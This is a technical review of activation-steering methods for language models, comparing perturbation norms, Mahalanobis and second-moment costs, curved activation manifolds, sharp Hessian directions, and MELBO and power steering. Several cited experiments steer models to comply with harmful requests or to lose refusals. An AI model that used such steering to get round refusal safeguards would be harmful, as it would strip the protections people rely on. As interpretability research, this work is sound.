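The length penalty produced by far the shortest vectors and the smallest change in output, but the reward was lower than without steering. The penalty was evidently too strong, and a weaker one might have done much better. Because the two penalties led to such different rewards, the experiment doesn't show which one changes the output less for the same reward.

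The other rows are more informative about length. AISP's vectors were almost eight times as long as MISVO's. If KL divergence grew with the square of length, AISP's would have been about 60 times as high, but it was only 6.4 times as high. KL divergence grows more slowly once perturbations are large, which probably explains some of the shortfall. Adding the Fisher penalty shortened the vectors by 28%. Under the same rule, that would cut the divergence to about 83, but it fell to 47.5, so the penalty seems to have changed the vectors' directions as well as their lengths.

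### Many vectors with nearly the same effect

If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then adding it to a steering vector v changes no logit, to first order. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) conclude that a model's behavior can't reveal a unique steering vector, since infinitely many others would produce the same outputs. The argument is sound for a single prompt if J has such directions. For it to hold across prompts, every prompt's Jacobian must map v₀ to zero, and the proof doesn't show that such a vector exists.

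Their experiments used five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v changed the traits' scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. A length of 1 may be small compared with v, which was a raw difference between mean activations. In a separate test, the difference in scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness.

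They also compared v with the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart and their scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions would normally move sentiment differently, so the similar scores could mean that neither moved it much.

When the added vector was as long as v, it shifted the logits by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as v did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this is less than the shift from replacing v with a random vector, but a replacement removes the effect of v as well as adding a new one. For formality in Qwen, v shifted the logits by 43.7 and the added vector shifted them by 40.9. If these shifts are at right angles, removing one and adding the other gives a distance of 59.9, close to the measured 57.8. These results therefore suggest that many vectors have nearly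 the same effect on a trait's score but quite different effects on the rest of the output.

The paper also estimates that 86 to 94% of dimensions have no measurable effect on the output. To get this figure, the researchers recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the rest as inert. However, pushing along a direction in which these activations never vary can still change the output. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

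The number of prompts also limits the result. The covariance of 200 activations can cover at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of dimensions would look inert in any model with Llama's width of 4,096. The published percentages also don't match the counts. By the paper's formula, 57 directions out of 4,096 leave 98.6% inert, and 139 out of 2,048 leave 93.2%. The paper reports 94.3% and 86.1%, which the formula would give for a model with 1,000 dimensions.

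G is a better basis for such an estimate because it measures how the output responds. Its low effective rank shows that, for a given prompt, a few directions account for most of the effect of small perturbations. But a large enough push along a weak direction still changes the output, and a direction that is weak on one prompt may be strong on another.

### Length as a tie-breaker

Suppose G ignores the second coordinate, so that (1, 0) and (1, 5) change the output equally, and suppose both raise the concept score equally. The extra 5 has no benefit on this prompt, and it could do harm on another prompt or through effects that the second-order formula leaves out. It is therefore sensible to break the tie by choosing the shorter perturbation, as *FishBack*'s theorem does when several perturbations share the smallest output change under G.

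Exact ties are rare, but near-ties are common when G has many tiny eigenvalues. The usual remedy is to replace G with G + αI, which adds ½α‖δ‖² to the objective. With a small α, length matters only in directions that barely change the output, while a very large α gives the downstream minimum-norm step again. The table applies this to the earlier example, measuring output change as the squared length of the change in the final vector.

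| α | Length of the push | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.08 |
| Very large | 0.56 | 2.77 |

With α = 0.01, the push is 26% shorter and the output changes by only 12% more. With α = 0.1, the push is much shorter still, but the output change doubles. *FishBack* sets α to the median of G's positive eigenvalues, so along half of the corresponding eigenvectors, length counts for more than the predicted output change. Giving length some weight is reasonable, because a push of length 8 may take the activation far beyond the region where J and H are accurate, and the output may then change more than predicted.

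## Does a shorter perturbation keep activations closer to natural ones?

During training, a language model's later layers adapt to the activations that ordinary text produces. If steering creates an activation unlike any of these, the model may produce incoherent text. Many people expect short perturbations to avoid this problem.

A shorter perturbation keeps the steered activation closer to the original one in Euclidean distance, but it does not always keep it closer to natural activations, which are those the model produces without steering. Natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose they average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. Starting from the average, a push of 5 along the second coordinate ends five standard deviations out, where natural activations almost never occur. A push of 10 along the first coordinate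 is twice as long but ends only one standard deviation out.

### Two opposite ways to weight a change

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average in standard deviations:

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here μ is the average activation and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the two pushes end at distances of 5 and 1.

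The same idea gives a squared Mahalanobis length for a perturbation x, xᵀC⁻¹x. Among all perturbations that raise a score v·h by a set amount, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length points along Cv, which is weighted toward directions in which natural activations vary a lot.

Nguyen and colleagues use the penalty xᵀMx, which has the opposite effect. M is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations, and it equals C when the average activation is zero. The perturbation with the smallest penalty points along M⁻¹v, so it avoids directions in which natural activations vary a lot. The table compares the penalties for v = (1, 1) and a desired increase of 1.

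| Cost to minimize | Perturbation | Length | Second-moment cost | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 25.3 | 0.50 |
| Second-moment cost | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis cost | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 98.0 | 0.10 |

The two weighted solutions have the same length and are nearly perpendicular. Each is the best of the three solutions by its own measure and the worst by the other's.

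They differ because they protect different things. Nguyen and colleagues want to leave other features alone, so they want the average squared change in a feature's score, (f·x)² for a feature with direction f, to be small. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so they use activations instead. An activation is roughly a sum of features, so M gives the most weight to features that appear often and strongly in text. Rare features get little weight, even important ones, although an engineer can change this by estimating M on different text.

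Minimizing Mahalanobis distance helps keep steered activations plausible. If the other coordinates vary linearly with the score, natural activations that score 1 above average differ from the overall mean, on average, by exactly the Mahalanobis solution. Steering this way therefore imitates how activations change when the feature is naturally stronger, including changes in whatever tends to accompany it. For example, if formal text in the data is often about law, a push toward formality also pushes toward law.

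Plausibility can't be the only aim. Of all the activations with a score of β, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is

μ + (β − v·μ) Cv / (vᵀCv)

The formula does not include the original activation h. In the example, a target of β = 1 would turn every activation into (0.99, 0.01), whatever the prompt. The result would be entirely natural but would contain no information about the text the model is supposed to continue.

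The contrast between the two penalties also depends on the average being zero. Since M = C + μμᵀ, M heavily penalizes a direction if activations are large along it, even if they hardly vary. With an average of (0, 20), M would have 100 and 401 on its diagonal, and its solution would be (0.8, 0.2), which is much closer to the Mahalanobis solution than to (0.01, 0.99), M's solution when the average is zero.

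### Does the second-moment cost reduce damage?

COAST, the method that Nguyen and colleagues built on this cost, doesn't simply add a multiple of M⁻¹v. It scales the activation h and the steering direction v to length 1, then looks for the steered activation h′ that solves

minimize (h′ − h)ᵀM(h′ − h) subject to ‖h′‖ = 1 and v·h′ = α

where α is the wanted cosine between the steered activation and v. The solution has the form

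h′ = (M + λI)⁻¹(Mh − κv)

with λ and κ set so that both conditions hold. Without the condition on length, λ would be zero and h′ − h would be a multiple of M⁻¹v. The condition generally gives the change a different direction. Afterwards, COAST restores the activation's original length.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated M from 100,000 tokens of web text, with each activation scaled to length 1. In their experiments, COAST started from the result of plain rotation, which treats all directions alike, and took one step toward the optimum. They steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured their accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of compliance, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with ordinary vector addition.

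Most of that advantage can't come from M, because plain rotation did almost as well. The table averages the results over all steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance: rotation, COAST | Accuracy: rotation, COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7%, 52.1% | 66.0%, 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7%, 54.8% | 60.1%, 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6%, 6.9% | 71.4%, 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3%, 19.5% | 71.9%, 72.2% |

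COAST and rotation both keep the activation's length constant, and both make smaller changes to activations that are nearly perpendicular to v. These shared features probably explain most of the improvement over vector addition. M might help more with a more exact solution, since a single step stays close to plain rotation.

The strong correlation between the second-moment cost and lost accuracy doesn't settle the question either. The data points come from two methods, each run at many strengths. Euclidean length also grows with strength, so it might predict lost accuracy just as well.

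### The strongest push that stays natural

Mahalanobis distance can set the length of a push instead of its direction. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, turn the minimum-norm problem around. Rather than the smallest push that reaches a target, they look for the largest one that keeps the activation within a natural range:

maximize α subject to d(h + αv) ≤ ε

They collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behavior, and d is the distance from this group. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. The vector v is the difference between this group's average and that of the other prompts. The squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the chosen α is the larger root of a quadratic equation, which is quick to solve at every token. If no value of α brings the activation within the limit, the method uses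 the value that comes closest.

The permitted length depends heavily on direction. Suppose the group has standard deviations of 10 and 1, as in the earlier example, with an average of zero and a limit of 2. Starting from (−5, 0), a push can be up to 25 long along the first coordinate but only 1.9 along the second.

This rule also moves activations that are already acceptable, which a rule like LiSeCo's leaves alone. It pushes an activation in the middle of the group out to the group's edge.

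Distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so Vogels and colleagues measure them only along the main directions of variation, which account for 40% of the variance. The limit therefore doesn't cover pushes that leave the natural range in other directions. This is a serious gap because a short push is most likely to leave the natural range in a direction with little variance.

They compared their method with contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and with MERA, another adaptive method. As they implemented it, MERA adds the local minimum-norm step whenever the score v·h is below a threshold, so the comparison is between a smallest-push rule and a largest-push rule that use the same kind of steering vector. For open-ended writing, they used three sets of prompts and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The score in the table is either the share of failures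 that steering corrected or, as a negative number, the share of good answers that it spoiled.

| Method | Average score | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Contrastive activation addition, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

MERA did worst on the refusal prompts, where its perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B was 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues had tuned MERA's threshold on a spam-detection task and reused it for every behavior. MERA made the smallest push that reached the threshold, but the threshold was probably unsuitable. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance caps the push without a target score.

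Larger perturbations did not necessarily make the text much less fluent. In Gemma-2-2B, the average α over all layers and tokens was between 0.12 and 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering and 0.08 for contrastive activation addition at strength 1. Average perplexity was only slightly higher for In-Distribution Steering (6.0 against 5.5). Yet the adaptive limit isn't always worth using. On the refusal prompts, a fixed strength of 1 scored almost as high on average across the six models (0.84 against 0.86), with lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8).

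The same team also tried different limits in Gemma-2-2B. Steering worked slightly better with looser limits, which is unsurprising because they allow stronger perturbations. The test measured only the effect on behavior, so it doesn't show whether 95% is a good limit.

### Natural activations along a curve

Mahalanobis distance describes natural activations as a single cloud around their average, but some sets of activations have a different shape. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, its activations for the twelve answers form a loop.

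Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January opposite July, and we want to steer halfway between them. Starting from January, a push of length 1 straight toward July ends at the center of the circle, where there are no natural activations. A longer push, of length 1.41, ends at April, which is on the circle. Mahalanobis distance would not reveal the problem with the shorter push, because the center is the average of all twelve months and so has a distance of zero.

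In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether following the curve helps. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and recorded its activations at layer 28. After reducing these to 64 dimensions, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along two paths from one answer to another, using 50 points per path. One path followed the curve, and the other was a straight line between the same endpoints.

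Probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure this, the team fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. They compared each steered output q with the nearest point p on that curve, using

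distance = −log Σ √( p(t) q(t) )

which is zero when the two distributions match. The table shows this distance accumulated along each path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight path's total was 2.8 times as high. The problem also occurs with concepts that don't repeat, such as letters and ages, which form an open curve rather than a loop.

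Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing a smooth series of natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the activations they found matched the curved path with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker (0.47 compared with 0.24). This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's behavior and isn't just a pattern in its activations.

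However, the straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so someone who wants to replace Monday with Friday can take the whole step in a straight line and still arrive at a natural activation. The curve matters for partial steps, and in most steering, people tune the strength by trial and error without a natural endpoint to aim for. Following a curve also requires examples at many points along it. These are easy to find for months and ages, but it is less clear what they would be for sycophancy or refusal.

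### Should steering preserve an activation's length?

Rotation methods are based on a different idea of what makes an activation natural. They change each activation's direction but keep its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* tests the reasoning behind this approach in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on data sets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

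Part of the reasoning is that concepts depend on an activation's direction and not its length, which seems to be correct. On a sentiment task, a linear probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate with the full activation and 92.4% with only its direction. With only the length, accuracy was 53.4%, close to the 50% from guessing. Across all the models and data sets, probes that used only length scored between 45% and 58%.

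It doesn't follow that steering should preserve length. Another experiment fixed the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, then multiplied the activation's length by factors from 0.9 to 1.2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its unsteered value.

| Cosine | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 | Behavioral gain at × 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
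| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 3.5 points |

Making the activation 20% longer helped most at steering strengths that badly damaged the text with or without the extra length. At a cosine of 0.7, it cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and raised the behavioral gain slightly, from 3.5 to 4.8 points, but perplexity was still more than 80 times its normal value. At a cosine of 0.3, steering already achieved most of its best behavioral gain, and the extra length made hardly any difference.

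The result is still evidence against minimizing the perturbation when the target is an angle. If an activation of length 1 is at right angles to the steering vector and the target cosine is 0.7, the shortest perturbation that reaches the target has length 0.70 and shrinks the activation to length 0.71. Preserving the activation's length takes a perturbation of length 0.76, and making the activation 20% longer takes one of 0.85. At this cosine, perplexity fell with every increase in activation length tested. Perplexity was therefore highest at the shortest activation length tested, and the shortest perturbation would make the activation shorter still.

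The paper suggests that a longer activation has more room for information about the context. It doesn't test this explanation, which is hard to accept because normalization removes most of the extra length before the next layer computes anything. The effect could also arise because later layers' outputs change the direction of a longer activation less.

A smaller experiment bears on the choice between the second-moment and Mahalanobis costs. It kept the cosine and the length fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21% for turns toward a random direction and by 32 to 43% for turns toward a direction in which activations vary a lot. The Mahalanobis cost penalizes movement in high-variance directions lightly and the second-moment cost penalizes it heavily, so the result favors the second-moment cost. A turn in a high-variance direction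 may well produce a natural activation that suits a different text. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two combinations of model and data set for each kind of direction.

### Equal length and angle, unequal damage

If a perturbation's length or angle determined the damage it does, perturbations with the same length and angle should be about equally harmful. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested this with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the text that activates them.

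In Qwen3-1.7B, the experiment suppressed three features together, labeled philosophy of mind, statements about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. It also perturbed activations along 50 random directions. Both kinds of perturbation had a length of about 1,000, made the activation 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, and rotated it by 50 degrees. The prompts included open-ended questions about the model's interests and practical requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe.

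Suppressing the three features sometimes produced text that kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of some of the content. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400.

In similar tests on two other models, some responses to practical requests broke down in simpler ways, such as repeating a word over and over. In Gemma-2-2B, this happened in 58.3% of responses when three features were strengthened and in 1.7% with random pushes of equal length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 20.8% when three features were suppressed and zero with random pushes.

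In Qwen, random pushes also reduced the variety of words, to 65% of its normal level, compared with 56% when the three features were suppressed. The detector for repeated words misses a lot. Strengthening the features in Llama instead of suppressing them reduced word variety to 42% of normal, compared with 94% for random pushes, but the detector flagged no responses.

Suppressing five other sets of three features in Qwen caused different damage. Each set was chosen so that its combined push had almost the same length as the original. None of the 360 responses contained the meaningless codes, but between 8% and 54% broke down in the simpler ways, depending on the set, compared with 4% for the original three features.

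These pushes were very large, more than half as long as the average activation in Qwen, so the results may not carry over to gentle steering. The results also don't fit the idea that damage depends on distance from natural activations. A random direction includes many components along which activations hardly vary, so the random pushes probably went further from natural activations, measured in standard deviations, than the pushes along features that the prompts activate. Yet the random pushes generally did less damage.

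## Does minimising the norm favour fragile directions?

A short perturbation can have a large effect only if it pushes in a direction that later layers amplify. This is useful when they amplify it equally for every input. If the amplification varies, the same vector may work on some prompts, do nothing on others and move the behavior the wrong way on the rest. Minimizing the norm doesn't account for this variation, so it can select a fragile direction over a reliable one. The evidence is indirect, so it is unclear how often this happens in real language models.

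### When an average hides the variation

An engineer who wants a single vector for all prompts can average the concept gradient over many prompts and compute the downstream minimum-norm step from the average. This step points along the average gradient, so it moves furthest in the directions where average gain is highest. Gain is the rise in the concept score per unit of push, and it can be negative.

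Take an invented layer with two coordinates. Pushing along the first raises the score by 2 per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across inputs. Pushing along the second raises it by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two gains are independent and normally distributed. For a step (x₁, x₂), the effect has

average = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂

spread = √(16x₁² + 0.0025x₂²)

where the spread is the standard deviation across inputs. The table compares three steps that all raise the score by 1 on average.

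| Step | Length | Spread | Inputs where the score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (0.47, 0.12) | 0.49 | 1.88 | 30% |
| Shortest that fails on at most 2.5% of inputs: (0.13, 1.50) | 1.50 | 0.51 | 2.5% |
| Least variable: (0.001, 1.995) | 2.00 | 0.10 | almost none |

The least variable step is about four times as long as the shortest one. Weakening the shortest step doesn't make it more reliable. Halving it halves both the average effect and the spread, so the score still falls on 30% of inputs.

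High gain is harmless if it varies little. If the standard deviation in the first coordinate were 0.2 instead of 4, the shortest step would have a spread of 0.09 and would almost never lower the score. The least variable step would have an only slightly smaller spread, 0.07, and would be twice as long.

The problem also largely disappears if the engineer recomputes the gradient for every prompt, as *FishBack* does. On a prompt with gains of −2 and 0.5, the shortest step is (−0.47, 0.12), which raises the score by 1 as intended. The problem arises when engineers use one vector for many prompts, as most people who steer models do.

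A local minimum-norm step doesn't depend on gain, so it doesn't favour erratic directions, but it may still contain some. Suppose the steering direction is (0.22, 0.97), with 5% of its squared length in the first coordinate. A push of length 1 raises the score by 0.93 on average, with a spread of 0.90, and lowers it on about 15% of inputs. The first coordinate causes 99.7% of the variance. Dropping it leaves a vector 97% as long that almost never lowers the score, but the average effect falls to 0.49. Restoring the original effect would take a push nearly twice as long, so a rule that minimises length would select the fragile vector.

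### The same formula as an attack

Researchers who attack image classifiers also look for small perturbations, often too small for a person to notice, that make the classifier get an image wrong. *Partial differential equation regularization for supervised machine learning* (2019) defines such an attack as the shortest vector that changes the predicted class. With Euclidean length and a linear approximation, the best direction is the gradient, as it is for the downstream minimum-norm step.

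*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) attacks classifiers that score an image for a list of concepts, then choose a class from those scores. If the second stage is linear, the local minimum-norm step is the smallest change to the concept scores that puts another class ahead of the true one. The difference between the two classes' weights takes the place of the steering direction.

The shared formula also suggests that the smallest perturbation may satisfy the chosen measure without changing the behavior. LiSeCo had this problem in Pythia, where its probe's scores barely correlated with those of a separate toxicity classifier.

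But short perturbations don't always rely on fragile directions. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) builds vectors from a classifier's activations near the boundary between two concepts. In that classifier, these vectors could change the predicted concept with shorter perturbations than the usual concept vectors needed, and they also worked for activations away from the boundary.

### The steering Hessian

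The most detailed study of fragile directions in language models is by Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They chose a token that might begin the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the behavioral loss as

loss = −log p(target token)

at the first position of the response. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts. If the steering vector changes by a small amount d,

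change in loss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient. In a sharp direction, the second term is large even for a small d. In a flat direction, it is close to zero.

The team tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, using three layers for each combination, for a total of 36 conditions. A full Hessian would have at least 12.8 million entries, so they estimated part of it from 12 prompts with 40 rounds of an iterative method. This took about 40 seconds per layer. They called the 15 directions with the most curvature "sharp" and the 15 with the least "flat".

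Curvature in the sharpest direction was 50 to 3,727 times as strong as in the flattest one. These ratios probably understate the true range, because the method finds only 40 of the 3,584 or 4,096 directions. In one condition, the ratio rose from 766 to 1,488 when the team ran 80 rounds instead of 20.

The steering vectors came from contrastive activation addition, and 1 to 5% of their squared length lay in the sharp directions, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector. Contrastive averaging therefore overrepresents the sharp directions, although it is not designed to find them.

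### Did the sharp directions reverse behavior?

To test the sharp directions, Azizi and colleagues steered with only the sharp part of each steering vector, after rescaling it. They report that this reversed the behavior in all 36 conditions, with anti-steering rates of 53 to 100%.

In these rates, an input counts as anti-steered if the target token ends up less likely than an opposing token, regardless of how likely each was without steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives the target token "Great" a probability of 10% and the opposing token 30%. If steering changes these to 20% and 25%, the input still counts as anti-steered, even though steering helped.

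Random vectors had rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sharp part were no higher than 86%. The other 17 were higher, including ten of Llama's twelve, so the sharp part may well have done something unusual there. But counting wrong-way shifts would require the unsteered probabilities.

Rescaling also makes the sharp part much stronger than it is in ordinary steering. The sharp part has 1 to 5% of the whole vector's squared length, so it is 10 to 22% as long as the whole vector. Rescaling it to full length multiplies it by 4.5 to 10.

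A single token is also a crude measure of behavior. The target token for refusal was "I", as in "I can't help with that", but a helpful answer can start with "I" too, as in "I'd be happy to". At layer 10 of Qwen, the sharp part had an anti-steering rate of 99% for refusal, which suggests that the model became more compliant. But in a separate test at the same layer of Qwen and one layer of Llama, the sharp part made the models refuse 95 to 97% of harmless requests. It produced mostly incoherent text on harmful requests at high strength. The sharp part seems to disrupt the model more than it reverses a particular behavior.

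The choice of token also affects which directions count as sharp. In one Llama condition, the team replaced the single target with several tokens for each side. The new sharp directions had an average cosine of 0.61 with the old ones (about 52 degrees). This is far more overlap than chance would produce, but the two sets are clearly different. Removing either set gave similar honesty scores, 0.83 and 0.85.

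### Removing the sharp part

A better test is to remove the sharp part from the steering vector and leave the rest unchanged. If P is the matrix that projects onto the sharp directions, the cleaned vector is

v_cleaned = v − Pv

which keeps at least 97% of the length. Azizi and colleagues wrote 50 responses per condition with each vector and scored the full text, so these results don't depend on the first token alone. The cleaned vector did better than the original in 25 of 25 conditions, covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when steered toward refusal.

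| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B, layer 12 | 52% | 68% | 88% |

The ranges cover different layers. A language model scored the Mistral responses in the table because a search for set phrases had missed many refusals, giving a refusal rate of 12% without steering.

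In Qwen and Llama, the original vector lowered the refusal rate below its unsteered level, and the cleaned vector raised it above that level. Reversing the original vector's sign was less effective than cleaning it: at layer 10 of Qwen, the reversed vector produced refusals 68% of the time and the cleaned vector 98%. Removing just the sharpest direction at that layer raised the rate from 44% to 90%. A small part of the vector was therefore doing much of the harm, which could not be detected from the vector's length.

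Results for sycophancy were weaker. The original vector made the models less honest, and cleaning it partly reversed this. In reruns of the ten sycophancy conditions with 200 responses each, cleaning raised honesty by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. At layer 14 of Llama, the team also varied how many directions they removed. Removing five worked best but only matched the honesty of the unsteered model, and removing 25 made the model less honest than the original vector did.

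All these tests used a strength of 3 or 5, and the team didn't check whether a weaker push with the original vector would have avoided the damage. At a strength of 3 in Llama, the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was about 19 at each position, whereas shifting a two-way prediction from 50/50 to 90/10 gives only 0.51. Removing the sharp part reduced the divergence by a factor of 3 to 4, but it was still very large.

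Azizi and colleagues attribute almost all of this divergence to the sharp part, because steering with it alone produced nearly as much. But for that test they had stretched it to about six times its original length. The drop in divergence after removing the sharp part is better evidence, because the cleaned vector was only about 1% shorter than the original. They also write that removal reduces curvature by a median factor of 4, but that number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the 16th largest and does not measure how much the curvature along the steering vector fell.

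Sharp directions also differ from those in which ordinary activations vary most. At layer 21 of Qwen, the two sets of 15 directions had an average cosine of 0.08, about what two random sets would have. Nguyen and colleagues' method penalizes directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot, so it would not reliably avoid sharp ones.

### Searching for high gain on purpose

If high gain were always erratic, vectors chosen for their gain would produce noise. MELBO, a method described in the post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, suggests otherwise. It adds a vector θ at an early layer and trains it to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. In its simplest form, it solves

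maximize Σ ‖h_later(θ) − h_later(0)‖² subject to ‖θ‖ = R

where the sum runs over the tokens of a prompt and R is a fixed length. Nobody tells it which behavior to look for.

MELBO searches for the largest change that a vector of a given length can cause, while a minimum-norm problem searches for the shortest vector that causes a given change. In a linear model, both problems have the same solution up to scale, the direction with the highest gain. Unlike in ordinary steering, any change in the later activations counts.

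For most prompts in the post, the vectors produced varied but fluent text over a range of lengths. Random vectors of the same length usually just rephrased the unsteered response, if they changed it at all. In Qwen-1.8B, a vector trained on one arithmetic prompt led the model to reason step by step, and accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. In a 14-billion-parameter model, some vectors led the model to interpret ambiguous questions, such as how to mine for diamonds, as being about a particular fantasy game.

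The post infers that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later computations use. The post's examples support this, but its author chose them by reading the results. The post discusses four of the 32 vectors trained on one harmful request, and most of the others only rephrased the refusal. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication with Llama-3.2-1B, trained 128 vectors and found several that matched recognizable features. A direction with a large effect for its length can therefore produce coherent behavior, but it doesn't always.

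Power steering replaces MELBO's training with linear algebra. It uses power iteration to find the direction with the highest gain under the Jacobian J between two layers. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component along each high-gain direction by the square of its gain. If two of these directions have gains of 3 and 1, five rounds multiply the ratio of the first component to the second by 59,049. The method can find several directions at once, and needs computation equivalent to about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers.

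In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand tested power steering on Qwen3-14B with seven evaluations of potentially risky behavior. Power steering and MELBO had stronger effects than contrastive activation addition, and their vectors transferred better between evaluations. Power steering performed almost as well as MELBO when measured by logits and slightly worse when a language model judged the generated text.

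Transfer between evaluations is hard to explain if the highest-gain directions are generally erratic. But this transfer doesn't show that the vectors worked on every input, because a vector can improve the average while making some inputs worse.

High-gain directions can also have a recognizable meaning on a single prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) examined Qwen 3 8B on the unfinished sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the". The strongest directions of a modified Jacobian corresponded to words such as "Bridge", "highway" and "Golden". So amplification can carry relevant information, although this example does not test whether the same directions matter on other prompts.

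### Telling useful gain from erratic gain

Curvature cannot separate the two, because it depends on squared effects. For any push,

average squared effect = (average effect)² + variance

In the invented example, a unit push along the first coordinate has an average squared effect of 4 + 16 = 20. A perfectly reliable direction, with a gain of about 4.47 on every input, would have the same average.

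The steering Hessian has this limitation because its main part is an average of squared effects. By the chain rule,

H = α² × average of (G + R)

where α is the steering strength. G is the pullback Fisher metric, here taken at the steered activation. R collects the later layers' second derivatives, with each logit's weighted by the difference between that token's probability and its target value (1 for the target token and 0 for the rest). *FishBack* shows that G is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian in optimization that leaves R out.

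Of the two matrices, only R depends on the target token, and it can be large when the model assigns that token a low probability. Azizi and colleagues argue that G usually dominates, so that sharp directions reflect the later layers more than the chosen behavior, and that the Jacobian varies erratically between inputs in these directions. That may be true, but a large G shows only that the effect is strong, not that it varies between inputs. A weak effect can also change sign, so flat directions aren't necessarily consistent either.

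One remedy is to average the Jacobian before squaring anything, as in the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *An exploration of the j lens* explains that a direction that changes the output in the same way on most prompts keeps its effect in the average, while effects that point in different ways tend to cancel. We can then divide the squared average effect by the average squared effect. In the invented example, this ratio is 20% for the first coordinate and 99% for the second, but gain alone would favor the first even after averaging.

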